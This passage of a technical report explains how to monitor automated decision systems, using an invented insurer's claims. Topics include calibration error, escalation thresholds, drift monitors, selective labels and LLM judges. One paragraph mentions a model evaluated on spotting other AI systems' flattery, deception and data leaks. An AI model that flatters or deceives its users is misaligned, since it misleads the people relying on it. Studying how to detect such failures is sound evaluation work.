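If the invented insurer's scores had been calibrated, the system would have been right on 92.5% of the claims in the lower band. Errors would have cost £7.50 a claim, and 0.90 would have been a good threshold. So the problem in the table is with the scores. If the table had shown 92.5% and the insurer had still been losing money in that band, the analyst would have had to look at the costs. If each error cost £200, for example, the same claims would cost £15 each to automate, even with calibrated scores.

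The reliability table can't show whether the threshold was wrong from the start or became wrong later. To find out, the analyst needs to know how much a review and an error each cost when the threshold was set. Per-decision records include the threshold and the time but not these costs, so the insurer should also keep a dated list of its cost estimates.

Error costs are harder to estimate than review costs. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied when a language model that moderates online content should hand a case to a person. They calculated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from projected business losses, mainly due to lost customers. By these estimates, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so the best threshold for calibrated scores would be 0.36.

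As printed, Bachar and colleagues' cost formula adds the full cost of an error whenever the system wrongly acts alone and also subtracts that cost whenever a reviewer catches an error, which counts the same cost twice. This is equivalent to doubling the cost of an error and moves the best threshold for calibrated scores to 0.68. But in their tests, a search between 0.35 and 0.70 consistently settled near 0.5. An organisation that copied this procedure could have a threshold that never fitted its costs, and checking the calibration of its scores would not reveal the mistake. Bachar and colleagues do acknowledge another weakness, which is that they treat both costs as fixed when the real costs depend on the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise.

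The cost of a review can also depend on how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system whose experts have limited capacity, so the cost of passing them one more case depends on the state of the queue. At the invented insurer, the proposed threshold of 0.95 would send handlers 3,200 claims a month instead of 2,000. If overtime and delays push the cost of each extra review above £16, the insurer is better off leaving the extra claims automated until it can fix the scores or hire more handlers.

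### Expected calibration error and what it misses

Many studies reduce a reliability table to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each band weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in band − mean confidence in band|

For the invented insurer's automated claims, this gives 0.15 × 0.085 + 0.85 × 0.005 = 0.017. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence in one band can't cancel underconfidence in another. This makes it a better measure than the difference between the two overall averages. But 0.017 is a very good result for a language model. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) reports 0.158 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.205 for GPT-5.5 when they predicted the outcomes of 200 human rights cases. A manager who compared the insurer's figure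 with those would see no problem, and the insurer would keep losing £7,200 a month.

Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, would be 0.085 here, which might prompt someone to investigate. *Socrates Loss* (2026) notes that the largest gap can matter more than the average when the stakes are high, but leaves the measure out of its evaluation because a nearly empty band can dominate it. The measure also ignores where the threshold is. If the system were right on only half the claims it scored around 0.60, the gap would be larger than 0.085, but those claims go to reviewers either way.

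The result also depends on how the analyst draws the bands. With one band from 0.90 to 1, the insurer's ECE would be 0.0085 instead of 0.017. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, describe ECE as the most widely used measure of miscalibration, though nobody can estimate it with guaranteed accuracy without further assumptions. They propose comparing cases with neighbouring scores instead of sorting cases into bands. This method should estimate the gap more accurately, but it still measures only the average gap.

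*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) belongs to a line of research that evaluates scores by how much their errors hurt the people who act on them. For a system with one known threshold, a simple version of this measure is the money lost on claims that fell on the wrong side. The £7,200 is more useful to the insurer than either calibration measure, although the insurer has to recalculate it whenever the costs change.

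Even perfect calibration would not guarantee sensible escalation. If the invented insurer's system gave every automated claim a score of 0.963, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone choose which claims to review. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a paper on models that label images pixel by pixel, distinguishes calibration, which is a property of the scores as a whole, from the high uncertainty on individual wrong cases that escalation requires.

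*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example. A model answers every question with confidence 0.8 and gets 80% right, so its ECE is zero. The 20% it gets wrong are all questions on which it confuses minutes with hours. Anyone who looked at the questions could predict every failure, but the model's confidence is the same on these questions as on the rest.

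Pooling different kinds of case can also make miscalibration look smaller. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how well Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions with probabilities instead of text, spots failures by other AI systems, such as flattery, deception and leaks of private data. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 when pooled across benchmarks, but the median within individual benchmarks was 0.168.

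Some of that difference is noise, because a small sample produces gaps even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. To allow for this, Guo and colleagues calculated the gap that perfectly calibrated scores would have produced on the same benchmarks. The median was 0.074, and on 24 of the 31 benchmarks the actual gap was larger than chance could easily explain. Jev ranked cases well within a benchmark, but its estimates of the failure rate were typically off by 12.5 percentage points. The estimates were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so pooling the benchmarks hid the errors. An insurer that checks calibration only across all its claims could miss the same problem in its travel or theft claims.

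### Thresholds that nobody set

Some systems have no explicit threshold to record. If an organisation tells a language model to ask for help when it is unsure, the model chooses when to escalate, and its threshold can only be inferred from its behaviour.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju worked out such implicit thresholds for their eight models from four families. Their five datasets covered loan approvals, Wikipedia comments, hotel cancellations, film preferences and, as a robustness check, dilemmas for self-driving cars. In each trial, a model first predicted what the people had decided, then received its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

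A model that escalates often may have low confidence in its answers, or it may have high confidence but a strict threshold for acting on them. To distinguish the two, the researchers gave the models a hint about how predictable each case was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate against the accuracy implied by the hint, and took the accuracy at which the line reached 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

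The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the hint gave an accuracy of 100%. Neither model size nor family reliably predicted the threshold. The smaller of two Qwen3.5 models had a threshold of 56% and the larger one 81%, while GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

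The researchers then removed the hints, measured how often each model escalated, and used its earlier curve to infer how accurate it implicitly took itself to be. This step produced the finding that models were overconfident about two-thirds of the time, and it revealed the opposite errors that cancel out in GPT-5-mini's near-perfect average. The individual estimates are probably rough, since some of the curves didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. But noise can't easily explain the broader result that self-confidence and caution were largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, still escalated often even though its implied estimate of its own accuracy was 97%.

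So a low escalation rate can mean that a model overestimates its accuracy or that its threshold allows a lot of risk, and an owner needs data on outcomes to tell which. If the hypothetical insurer used such an agent, it could group past claims by type, calculate how often the agent's proposals were right in each group, and find the accuracy below which the agent usually escalates. If the agent escalates about half the claims in groups where it is right 70% of the time, its threshold is near 0.70, well below the 0.90 implied by the insurer's costs.

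Stating the costs in the prompt helps some models more than others. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the right threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without the costs in its prompt and 64% with them. Combining the stated costs with extra reasoning raised this to 79%. Further training on worked examples brought it close to 100%, but each test case included a hint giving the accuracy, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its success rate fell to about 84%. A claims system gets no such hint, so the insurer would have to supply reliable accuracy figures from its own records.

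### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Scores can also become inaccurate when nobody has changed the system. Medical researchers call this calibration drift, and they were studying it before language models came into use. Their models usually estimate the risk that a patient has or will develop a condition, rather than the chance that a decision is right, but a hospital that acts when the estimated risk is above a threshold relies on the estimates in the same way.

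Clinical models are usually tested on how well they rank patients, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, but at the invented insurer it would mean that no score reached 0.90 and all 10,000 claims went to reviewers.

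An early study, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept ranking patients well but overestimated their risk, largely because the rate of kidney injury had changed. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the machine learning models.

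Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, trained a model on 2016 survey data to predict who had lost six or more teeth, then left it unchanged. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its calibration had worsened. There were 79 actual cases for every 100 the model predicted, compared with about 101 in 2016, and its expected calibration error (ECE) had risen from 0.007 to 0.035. Over the same period, the share of respondents who had lost that many teeth fell from 20.2% to 16.3%.

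Moving a model to a new site can have the same effect as the passage of time. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a study of thyroid cancer that resists a standard treatment, reports an AUC near 0.90 at a new site, but only 61 actual cases for every 100 predicted. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) illustrate how this happens with a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underestimate the risk at one where 20% do.

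Drift in the probabilities doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues followed models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals (*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, 2024). Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the models' net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones at a given threshold, didn't change significantly at the thresholds that mattered. This fits Chow's rule, since a shift that carries few patients across the threshold changes few decisions. However, only about 2% of patients had sepsis and even fewer had delirium at one of the hospitals, so a modest loss of net benefit would have been hard to detect.

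The right repair depends on the type of drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, based on a decade of records from Polish intensive care units, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, but the weight given to each factor is still about right, so re-estimating the baseline risk is enough. In structural drift, the factors have become more or less important, and the model needs refitting. The link between many individual factors and death had changed in these records, but the model as a whole showed only level drift because the changes partly offset one another.

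### Choosing a remedy

When scores are miscalibrated, recalibration can correct them by replacing each score with the accuracy that past outcomes support. The hypothetical insurer would turn a score of about 0.925 into 0.84, so claims in that band would fall below the existing 0.90 threshold and go to handlers.

The simplest kind of recalibration multiplies the odds implied by every score by the same factor. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on heart complications of Kawasaki disease, did this when 2.4% of patients had the complication at one hospital and 9.7% at another. This method suits level drift, but it would not suit the invented insurer. The factor that lowers 0.925 to 0.84 also lowers 0.98 to about 0.95, although 98.5% of those claims are right. The insurer needs a correction that varies with the score, such as isotonic regression, which fits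 a step function that never decreases to the observed accuracies.

Recalibration of this kind preserves the order of the scores, apart from some ties. With a single threshold, recalibrating the scores and keeping 0.90 can therefore send the same claims to review as leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.95. But recalibrating makes the threshold easier to update later. If an error starts to cost £200, an insurer with accurate scores can get its new threshold, 0.95, from the formula, while one that moved the threshold to make up for bad scores has to search the outcomes again. Either way, the insurer should record the original score alongside any corrected one, or next year's analyst won't be able to compare the two periods.

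Moving the threshold is the right remedy when the scores are accurate but the threshold doesn't match the costs, either because the costs changed or because it was set wrongly from the start. If the cost of a review rises to £20 and an error still costs £100, the invented insurer's threshold should fall to 0.80. Recalibration wouldn't help, because the scores are already accurate.

The new cut-off may leave few decisions to automate. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested language models that mark students' short answers and found that their confidence scores bunch near the top of the scale, so a cut-off chosen by intuition means little. With a tolerable error of 5%, even the best runs could mark only about 11% to 20% of answers without human help.

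Separate thresholds work better when the same score corresponds to different accuracy for different kinds of case. Suppose 400 of the 1,200 claims in the invented insurer's lower band are travel claims, and the system gets 64% of these and 94% of the other 800 right, which gives the 84% in the table. Raising the threshold to 0.95 for all claims saves £7,200 a month. Raising it only for travel claims saves £10,400, because the insurer avoids paying handlers £10 per claim to check the other 800, where errors cost an average of £6 per claim.

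Recalibrating all the scores together wouldn't fix this, because a travel claim and a theft claim that both score 0.925 would get the same corrected score. Dey and colleagues show that recalibration can correct how scores map to accuracy but can't add information the scores lack. The insurer could recalibrate each segment separately, or build a better score from more information. Bachar and colleagues built a better score by combining several signals from a moderation model's output. On one set of text, their score separated GPT-4o-mini's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.93, up from 0.84.

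Segments can also need different thresholds because their errors cost different amounts, even when the scores are perfect. If a wrong decision costs the invented insurer £500 on a house claim and £40 on a vet bill, the threshold should be 0.98 for house claims but only 0.75 for vet bills.

Each additional threshold needs its own outcome data, and small segments have little. Guo and colleagues refitted Jev's threshold on each benchmark using ten labelled cases. The median F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.71 to 0.79. But the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. Where the labels were trustworthy, the default threshold of 0.5 did just as well, and refitting on ten cases made the results slightly worse. For an insurer with ten resolved claims in a segment, the general threshold is probably safer unless the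 costs in that segment are clearly different.

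## What can be learned when outcomes arrive late or never

In the reliability table, the invented insurer knew the outcomes of all 8,000 automated claims, but a real insurer would know only some. Some outcomes arrive late, some can be observed only after one of the possible decisions, and some change because of the decision.

Late outcomes are the easiest to handle, as long as the analyst compares decisions of the same age. Suppose that by the end of July, appeals have overturned 3% of the invented insurer's January refusals but only 0.5% of its June refusals. These figures aren't comparable, because customers refused in June have had one month to appeal and those refused in January have had six. The fair comparison is between June's 0.5% and the share of January refusals that appeals had overturned by the end of February.

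### A refused loan cannot default

A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the "selective labels problem". Their main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. The known outcomes come from people whom somebody considered safe enough to approve or release, so these people are not a random sample.

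In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Loan officers had made all the past decisions. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right, but there was no repayment data when an officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved.

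An analyst can still put limits on a system's results when some outcomes are unknown. Suppose a lender's officers approve 700 of 1,000 applications, and a proposed system would approve 650 of those plus 70 that the officers refused. If 20 of the 650 borrowers defaulted, the system's 720 loans would have led to between 20 and 90 defaults, a default rate of 2.8% to 12.5%. As D'Amour explains, the width of such a range depends on the share of cases that people refused and the system would approve. Following the 650 borrowers for longer would not narrow the range.

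Getting a single figure requires assumptions. If loan officers approved one in ten applicants of a certain kind, the analyst could count each approved loan ten times, to represent that applicant and nine who were refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that chance determines which outcomes are known among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of a known outcome.

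Both assumptions often fail. An officer may refuse an applicant because of something said in an interview that never reached the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that unrecorded factors like this can affect both the decision and the outcome, which makes evaluations misleading. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people always decide some cases the same way because the answer looks clear to them. If officers refuse every applicant of a certain kind, there are no loans from that group to weight more heavily.

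Lakkaraju and colleagues got around the unrecorded factors by using differences in leniency between decision-makers, a method they called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the ten that the model scores as riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 80 failed to return. All 80 outcomes are known, so the analyst can compare the count with the strict judge's. The method works only if cases reach the judges more or less at random, and it can't evaluate a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

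The hypothetical insurer has a similar gap among the claims it pays, since few customers report a wrong payment. Reviewers judge the claims that are escalated, but many automated payments will never have a recorded outcome.

### Predictions that change what happens

A correct warning can prevent the event it predicted. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem, known as performativity, using an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians book follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, some of whom then stay well.

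Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of returning without a follow-up appointment. Clinicians give all of them appointments, which halve the risk, and about 20 return. If the records contain only the predictions and outcomes, the algorithm will seem to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. This apparent error will grow as clinicians trust the algorithm more and act on more of its predictions.

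*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. If a patient gets extra treatment because of the warning, nobody can observe whether they would have developed septic shock without it.

Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden rise in patients' true risk and compared several ways of monitoring the readmission algorithm. A naive monitor, which ignored the effect of the appointments, performed inconsistently. When the change affected all patients, this monitor raised the alarm sooner than any other method, but partly because its measure of accuracy had already dropped when the hospital started using the algorithm, before patients' risk rose. In other simulations it was among the slowest.

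The other methods took account of which patients had a follow-up. The most powerful one checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, given the treatment they received. It can work with ordinary hospital records, but only if they include everything about the patients that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcomes. Assigning follow-up appointments partly at random removes that requirement. In the simulations, though, randomising sped up detection only when the change affected the risk of patients with a follow-up, which was the less common treatment.

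Fraud warnings can have the same effect in insurance. If the invented insurer's system flags a claim and the customer withdraws it after a handler asks for an interview, nobody learns whether the claim was fraudulent. The record therefore needs to include how staff responded to the system's output.

### Two identical Junes

In two hypothetical scenarios, the invented insurer receives the same 10,000 claims in June, with the same documents, and its system gives them the same scores and makes the same decisions. The law is unchanged in the first scenario. In the second, a court has just ruled that policies cover flooded basements, so 150 of the automated refusals are wrong.

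Until the first appeals arrive, the two sets of records are identical, so any average, chart or statistical test gives the same result in both worlds. An alarm that sounds in the second world would also sound in the first, where nothing is wrong.

The court ruling causes pure concept drift, which records without outcomes can't reveal. They can still reveal covariate shift, and a common measure of it is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts cases into bands, by score or by one of the inputs, and compares each band's share of cases now with its share in a reference period:

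PSI = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

The index is zero if no share has changed, and a change in any band increases it. In an ordinary month, 20% of the invented insurer's claims score below 0.90, 12% score between 0.90 and 0.95, and 68% score higher. If a hard winter changes these shares to 30%, 15% and 55%, the lowest band contributes 0.10 × ln 1.5, or 0.041, and the index is 0.075.

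Financial firms commonly treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift. The hard winter would not count as significant by that standard, although escalations had risen by half. If escalations had doubled, giving shares of 40%, 15% and 45%, the PSI would have been 0.24.

### Eleven years of loans

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested how much such measures can detect, using 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018 through Lending Club, a US online lender. He trained a simple logistic regression model on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then left it unchanged and compared each later year with 2008.

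He used four monitors. Two were PSIs, one for the model's scores and one for inputs such as income and loan size. The third measured the entropy of the predictions, which is highest when the model gives a loan a 50% chance of default. The fourth was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for the model's confidence, which is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. A combined alarm, which ran from 0 to 1, added up the weights of the monitors that exceeded their fixed limits.

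Solozobov then damaged copies of the data in three ways, increasing the damage over the first five years and holding it constant after that. The table gives the largest rise in each PSI relative to the undamaged data for the same year.

| Scenario | What Solozobov changed | Largest rise in input PSI | Largest rise in score PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Added random noise to three inputs, including income | 1.839 | 0.921 |
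| Mixed shift | Added the same noise and reversed 2% to 20% of the outcomes | 1.839 | 0.921 |
| Pure concept drift | Reversed 3% to 25% of the outcomes and left the inputs alone | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are exact for all four monitors in all ten years because none of the monitors uses outcomes. Solozobov presents them as a check that no outcomes had leaked into the calculations. By the end he had reversed the outcomes of a quarter of the loans, and no reading had changed. The mixed shift shows the same limit, since its readings were identical to those for the noise alone.

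The monitors responded to the noise, but usually less than the largest rises suggest. In 2013 Solozobov added noise with twice the natural spread of each input, and the input PSI rose only from 1.890 to 1.944, while the score PSI rose from 1.029 to 1.211. The other two readings fell slightly, which might have wrongly reassured someone watching them.

The input PSI was already high in 2013 because the real loans had changed so much since 2008. Even without added damage, the combined alarm was at 0.583 in 2009 and 0.833 in 2011. From 2012 on it stayed at its maximum of 1, so added damage could not raise it. The noise changed the combined alarm only in 2011, when it pushed the score PSI over its limit a year early.

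Some of the alarm had little to do with change. The entropy monitor's limit was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a model that gives every loan a 15% chance of default has an entropy of 0.61, so a steady, accurate model could exceed the limit every year. The size of the drift was also a poor guide to loan outcomes. Between 2013 and 2016, the score PSI fell from 1.03 to 0.70, while the default rate rose from 16% to 24%.

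Few lenders would use a 2008 model until 2018 without refitting it. Solozobov describes the design as a stress test, and the saturation comes partly from comparing every year with 2008. When he applied the same method to 590,540 online payments over six months, the input PSI stayed below 0.07 unless he added damage. A lender could avoid saturation by updating the reference period each year, but then a slow drift might never look large, even if it became a major change over a decade.

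A bigger problem for anyone who wants to use these figures is that they depend on an offline comparison. Solozobov could subtract the reading for the undamaged data from the reading for the damaged data, but a lender in 2013 would have had only one set of data. It would have seen an input PSI of 1.944, with no way of knowing that 1.890 was normal for that year. Solozobov suggests watching the size and speed of change in each measure instead of relying on the combined alarm, but he has not yet worked out a rule for this.

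A real shift can also be harmless. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. For the invented insurer, an unusual number of burst-pipe claims would raise the PSI even if the system handled all of them correctly.

### Complaints, overrides and other indirect signs

Some signals come from people who know things the inputs don't include. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov lists seven kinds of proxies, which are measurements that stand in for missing outcomes. One kind comes from daily operations and includes the rates of manual review, refusals, complaints and overrides. In the second of the two Junes, some customers would have read about the court ruling and complained about their refusals, so the complaint rate could rise months before the first ombudsman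 decision.

Operational signals such as complaints and overrides take days or weeks to appear, and they can change for many reasons besides drift. Complaints may rise because the insurer has added a complaint button to its app, and overrides may fall because experienced handlers have left and their replacements are reluctant to disagree with the system. Solozobov rates operational signals as moderately good at detecting concept drift, and monitors of scores and inputs as useless for it. But these ratings are his own judgement, and his experiments did not include operational signals.

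Agreement with a second model can also serve as a proxy for outcomes. If the two models used to agree on 97% of claims and now agree on 90%, something has probably changed. But if both were trained on claims decided before the court ruling, both will still refuse claims for flooded basements, and their agreement will stay high.

Another approach is to extrapolate from the outcomes that arrive first. Suppose that a quarter of the invented insurer's overturned refusals usually come to light within a month. If 10 come to light in the first month, the insurer can expect about 40 in total. However, a newspaper article about the right to appeal might prompt people to act sooner. The insurer could then see 20 in the first month and expect 80, even if the total will still be 40.

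A monitoring team can also estimate accuracy from the confidence scores, but this assumes that the scores are calibrated. In the reliability table, the invented insurer's scores imply about 226 errors among the 8,000 automated claims, but the true number is 294. In the band between 0.90 and 0.95, they imply 90 errors, but the true number is 192. As Solozobov points out, concept drift makes such estimates wrong just when they are most needed, because confidence scores can stay high for decisions that are no longer right.

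### Reviewing a random sample

The most dependable remedy is to have people check a random sample of the decisions the system made alone. The results arrive within days and cover payments that nobody would have complained about. A handler who knows about the court ruling can also mark the refusals of basement claims as wrong, which adds the information missing from the records.

Suppose the invented insurer can afford 160 such reviews a month, for £1,600 in total. If it draws them uniformly from the 8,000 automated claims, only about 24 will fall in the doubtful band between 0.90 and 0.95, where the system is right 84% of the time. The insurer needs to know whether accuracy in that band is above or below the 90% break-even point, but 24 reviews are too few to determine this, because the estimate could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

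It can learn more by drawing 100 of the claims from the doubtful band and 60 from the rest. Suppose the reviewers find that 84 of the 100 and 59 of the 60 were right:

| Score band (invented data) | Automated claims | Reviewed | Found right | Claims each review represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–0.95 | 1,200 | 100 | 84 | 12 |
| Above 0.95 | 6,800 | 60 | 59 | 113.3 |

Adding up the reviews gives 143 right out of 160, or 89.4%. This understates the system's accuracy because the doubtful band supplied 62.5% of the sample but only 15% of the claims. Weighting each band by its share of the claims gives 0.15 × 84% + 0.85 × 98.3%, or 96.2%, close to the true figure of 96.3%. A manager who saw only the unweighted figure might shut down a system that works well on most claims.

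With 100 reviews, the margin of error in the doubtful band shrinks to about 7 points, giving a range of 77% to 91%, which still barely includes 90%. If a second month gives similar results, the combined range will be roughly 79% to 89%, and the insurer will have good evidence for raising the threshold. The margin for the overall estimate is about 3 points whether the draw is even or uneven.

Rare problems are harder to find. A uniform sample of 160 would include about three of the 150 wrongly refused basement claims, and in about one month in twenty it would include none. Three errors of the same kind might prompt a handler to investigate, but would be too few to measure how common the problem was.

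Reviewers' own mistakes also distort the result. If they give the wrong verdict on 3% of claims, whether the system was right or wrong, they will reject about 6.5% of decisions when only 3.7% are wrong. This happens because most decisions are correct, so most of the reviewers' mistakes are rejections of correct decisions. The insurer can reduce the problem by having a second person check every apparent error. Hiding the system's decision from the first reviewer also helps, because the reviewer might otherwise just agree with it.

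Reviewing files cannot supply every missing outcome. A handler can often tell from the file whether a theft claim was valid, but no reviewer can tell from a loan file whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find out, a lender would have to approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse, and accept the losses. To test its readmission algorithm this way, a hospital would have to withhold some follow-up appointments at random, which is much harder to justify.

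### Language models as reviewers

Having people review all 8,000 automated claims would cost the invented insurer £80,000 a month. A language model could check them for far less, and companies already use models to evaluate the output of other AI systems, but the model's assessments are also predictions and can be wrong.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes how those errors affect a measured accuracy rate:

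share judged right = accuracy × share of right decisions accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong decisions accepted

Suppose a model judge accepts 95% of the invented insurer's right decisions and 20% of its wrong ones. If the insurer's system is right 96.3% of the time, the judge will accept about 92.2% of all decisions. The system will appear to make about twice as many errors as it does, and judging more claims won't correct this.

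If the insurer knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the share of decisions that were actually right as (0.922 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), which again gives 0.963. The denominator measures how well the judge separates right decisions from wrong ones. If the judge accepted 85% of the wrong decisions instead of 20%, the denominator would be only 0.10, and a one-point error in the share judged right would change the estimate by ten points.

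The judge's error rates can also depend on whose work it is judging. Fiedler had two judges grade exam answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Mistral Large's raw verdicts understated Gemma's accuracy and overstated Qwen's, so Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate than Qwen.

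Correcting both results with a single set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

A judge is more useful when it adds to human reviews than when it replaces them. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a small set of human labels gives an imprecise estimate, while a large set of model labels gives a biased one. Suppose the invented insurer's judge accepts 92.2% of all 8,000 decisions but, after weighting, only 92.0% of the 160 that people also reviewed. The sample was apparently a little harder than the month as a whole, so the insurer can raise the human estimate from 96.2% to 96.4%. The adjustment should be smaller if the judge is poor. With a good enough judge, the combined estimate can be more precise than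 one from human labels alone, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Judges also differ in how strict they are. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Every model's marks correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models' average marks differed by up to 219 points. At a pass mark of 600, one strict model failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human marks. Adjusting it with 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but it then passed another 16% that had failing human marks. Asking a model to mark the same essay several times made its marks more stable but not more accurate.

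Changing the judge's version can also change the results. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average mark, by as much as 133 points. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, one new version gave 93% of research proposals the same score but wrote a different justification for each. An insurer whose error rate jumped after such an update could mistake a change in the judge for a fault in its claims system.

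Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the claims system has changed. The judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled cases, called anchors. A change in the claims system can't affect these old cases, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In Li's tests, this method detected an unannounced version change in all 60 runs, and it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs after somebody had made the judge's instructions stricter. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Sequential tests avoid this problem. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to catch four of the five version changes, but the smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100.

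Anchors can't reveal every failure. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when the cases or the policies change. After the court ruling on flooded basements, a judge with the old policy guidance would approve the invented insurer's wrongful refusals. Its scores on the anchors would stay the same, and any basement claims among the anchors would still have human labels from before the ruling. The insurer would find the error only by having people who know about the ruling review new claims.

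## Telling a worse version from a harder month

Suppose the invented insurer switches from version A to version B on 1 March, and a larger share of its automated decisions then turn out to be wrong. Version B may be worse than A. But the claims in March may also have been harder, or a court may have changed the right answer to some of them. In either case, A would have done badly too.

Version-wise performance drift is a difference in performance between versions on comparable cases. An unchanged version can also decay when the claims or the law change. Going back to version A would correct the drift but not the decay, because A would refuse claims for flooded basements just as B does.

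A simple before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a worse version from a harder month. All of A's claims arrived before 1 March and all of B's arrived afterwards, so the version, the date and the case mix changed together.

### Better on every kind of claim, worse overall

Here are the last 10,000 automated decisions by version A and the first 10,000 by version B, assuming that the insurer eventually learns every outcome:

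| Claims (invented data) | A: decisions | A: share right | B: decisions | B: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9,000 | 97% | 6,000 | 98% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 80% | 4,000 | 82% |
| All | 10,000 | 95.3% | 10,000 | 91.6% |

Version B did better on both kinds of claim, but its overall result was 3.7 points worse because it had four times as many hard claims, which both versions get wrong more often. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

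Standardisation removes the effect of case mix by working out how each version would have scored on the same mix. The analyst first picks a reference mix, such as A's, which was 90% simple and 10% hard. The next step is to multiply B's accuracy on each kind of claim by that kind's share of the reference mix, and add the results:

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 82% = 96.4%

On that mix, A scored 95.3% and B would have scored 96.4%, so B is 1.1 points better. B actually scored 91.6% because its claims were harder.

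The size of B's lead depends on the reference mix. On B's mix, A would have scored 90.2%, which puts B 1.4 points ahead. If each version were better at a different kind of claim, the choice of mix could decide which one scores higher, so the insurer should use the mix it expects to face next. B's 2-point lead on hard claims could also be due to chance, because A decided only 1,000 of them and the margin of error is nearly 3 points. B's lead on simple claims is smaller but much more certain.

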